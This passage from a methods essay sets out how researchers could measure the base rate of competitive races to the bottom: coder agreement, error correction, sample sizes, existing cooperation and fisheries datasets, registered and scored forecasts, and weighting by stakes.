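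The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. On overall success, one trio of coders scored 1. Another agreed two thirds of the time but scored −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Many of the team's scores were above 0.65, just short of the 0.70 that researchers usually accept.

Correcting the agreement between coders for chance is especially important when the outcome is rare. Two coders who each independently label a random 10% of settings as races will agree on 82% of settings on average.

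Coders' expectations could also bias their judgments. One group should judge whether the standard fell, using records that omit the number of rivals. A second group should rate the competition, using documents written before the outcome. Neither group should know that the study is about races to the bottom. Coders should submit their answers before discussing them, because Ratajczyk and colleagues suspect that their own meetings favoured whoever argued most forcefully. They also recommend a trial on a random subset and later spot checks, since coders may drift from the rules over time.

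If some errors remain, the researchers can estimate how often they occur by having experts investigate a few dozen settings thoroughly. Suppose the coders catch 80% of real races and wrongly flag 10% of the other settings. If 10% of all settings are real races, the coders will report 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 17%. The researchers can recover the true rate by computing (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), which is 10%. This correction also widens a five-point margin of error to about seven points.

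### Competition, restraints and comparison cases

The researchers have to measure how intense the competition is before they know the outcome. They could record profit margins, how easily customers can switch, and the share of competitors that closed in the previous five years. They should also record which of Alexander's four restraints were present at the start and how strong each was.

Standards also fall without competition. A monopoly can let its service decay, and a government that isn't competing for investment can cut its inspectors to save money. The sample therefore needs to include settings with little competition for comparison, like the New York garages that tested only their own organisation's cars. If standards fell in 20% of the highly competitive settings and 15% of the less competitive ones, competition would explain only about five of those 20 percentage points, assuming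 the two groups were otherwise alike.

Settings with more and less competition won't be entirely alike, because competition tends to be fierce in particular industries and places. Researchers can match settings by size, country and type of value, or look for changes that made competition fiercer in some places and not others, such as the English hospital reform.

### How many settings

If *p* is the rate the researchers expect and *m* is the margin of error they will accept, the number of settings they need for 95% confidence is

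*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

For a rate of 20% and a margin of five points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05², or about 246. The second part of the table uses the standard formula for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Aim | Settings needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of 20% to within 5 points | 246 |
| Estimate a rate of 20% to within 3 points | 683 |
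| Estimate a rate of 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
| Tell a rate of 30% from one of 15% | 118 in each group |
| Tell a rate of 20% from one of 15% | 903 in each group |

Testing whether races are pervasive takes much less work than measuring their rate precisely. If 20% of 30 sampled settings turned out to be races, the margin of error would be about 14 points, which would put the rate well below half. Finding out how much of the rate is due to competition takes the most work.

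These numbers include only settings where a race was possible, so if a race was impossible in half of the settings drawn, the researchers have to draw 492 to keep 246. The numbers also hold only if the settings are independent. Ten garage markets in one state share the same inspectors and laws, so they provide less information than ten markets in ten states. If the researchers draw ten settings from each industry, and outcomes within an industry have a correlation of 0.2, they need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many settings, or about 689.

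### Collections that already exist

Several research groups have already done parts of this work. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. Experts coded the studies on 312 variables, then recoded a random tenth of the articles and dropped the variables with too little agreement between coders. Anyone can select studies on the project's website and combine their results.

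The databank can show what makes people cooperate once they are in a trap, but not how often people are in one, because it includes only studies in which researchers set up a potential trap. Participants in these studies faced a conflict of interests in the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game or a shared resource that everyone can deplete. Also, 41% of the studies come from the United States, and the collection as described stops in 2017.

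The replication data for *Homo cooperans* (Falk, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) cover a more representative group of people, with 101,123 participants in 125 countries playing one two-player game for money. The experiment is an excellent sample of humanity but covers only one situation, whereas the Dutch diaries covered thousands of situations but far fewer people.

Libraries of shared-resource cases come closer to real competition. Ostrom's team began one in the 1980s, and another covers forests in many countries. They record outcomes, rules and monitoring, which are most of what a study of restraints would need. But each library codes its cases differently, and researchers do not always publish the coding scheme. The 57 questions that Ratajczyk and colleagues asked also don't directly measure how hard the users were competing. Like the studies of Ostrom's principles, the libraries contain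 only places that interested a researcher.

FAO's list of fish stocks is the best sampling frame of these, but it records the state of the fish and doesn't show whether competition caused it. A team could fill that gap by drawing 246 stocks from the list and coding each one's history, which would cost far less than a study of all competition.

### Predictions with a date

Researchers could also collect every claim published in a given month that a race is happening now, ask each author for a measurable outcome, a date and a probability, and register the answers where nobody can edit them. For corporate tax, the prediction might be that the OECD's average rate, which was 21.2% in 2026, will be below 19% in 2031. For nuclear weapons, it might be that the number of warheads available for use, 9,745 in January 2026, will pass 11,000 by January 2031.

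The registration should also specify the measurement method. FAO's estimate of the share of stocks fished sustainably moved by about two percentage points when it changed its list of stocks, which is enough to make a prediction come true by accident.

When the date arrives, the researchers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the race occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a pessimist gives each of 20 alleged races a 90% chance and five of them occur. The pessimist's average score is (5 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81) ÷ 20, or 0.61. A sceptic who gave each race a 25% chance would score 0.19, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

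Registering forecasts only for settings that people have raised alarms about would show how often alarms come true, which is different from the base rate of races. People raise alarms about settings that already look bad, and they miss races that nobody is watching. The researchers should therefore also register forecasts for an equal number of settings drawn at random, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

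Warnings can also prevent the races they predict. If a forecast of a tax race helps persuade governments to adopt a minimum rate, the forecaster will lose points even though the warning worked. It would be better to predict what will happen if governments adopt no binding limit, and to score the prediction only if they adopt none. Researchers would have to define "binding" in advance, because otherwise forecasters whose predictions failed could claim that some limit had prevented the race.

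### Stakes, boundaries and new technology

A simple count gives a price war between two bakeries the same weight as a nuclear arms race. Weighting settings by the number of people affected, or the money at stake, reduces this problem when the differences are moderate but fails when they are extreme. If 245 settings have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the weighted rate is about as reliable as a sample of 1.5 settings, because the largest one has most of the total weight. The few contests that could be fatal therefore need separate study.

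The boundaries between settings are arbitrary too. The nine AI companies that the Future of Life Institute grades could be one market, three national ones or 36 pairs of rivals, so a race among them could add anywhere from one to 36 races to the count. Counting by pairs is also why the world wars were so influential in the studies of arms races. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving each market a total weight of 1, however many pairs they divide it into. They can also calculate the rate at more than one level. If it stays near 20% whether they count markets or pairs, the boundaries matter little. If it changes a lot, they should publish both figures, because no statistical method can determine which division is correct.

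Past rates may not hold for new technology, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. Modelling helps if the technology changes how common a restraint on races is but not how well it works. Suppose races occur in 10% of settings where customers can judge quality and 40% of settings where they can't, and customers can judge quality in 80% of settings today. The overall rate is 16%. If new products were so complicated that customers could judge quality in only 30% of settings, the model would predict a rate of 31%.

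That forecast assumes that the 10% and the 40% stay the same. Researchers can check this by testing the model on technologies left out when fitting it. For instance, they could fit it to settings from before the internet and see whether it predicts the races that came afterwards. They can't test it this way for a technology that removes several restraints at once, as Alexander expects copied minds to do, because the sample would contain no settings like it.
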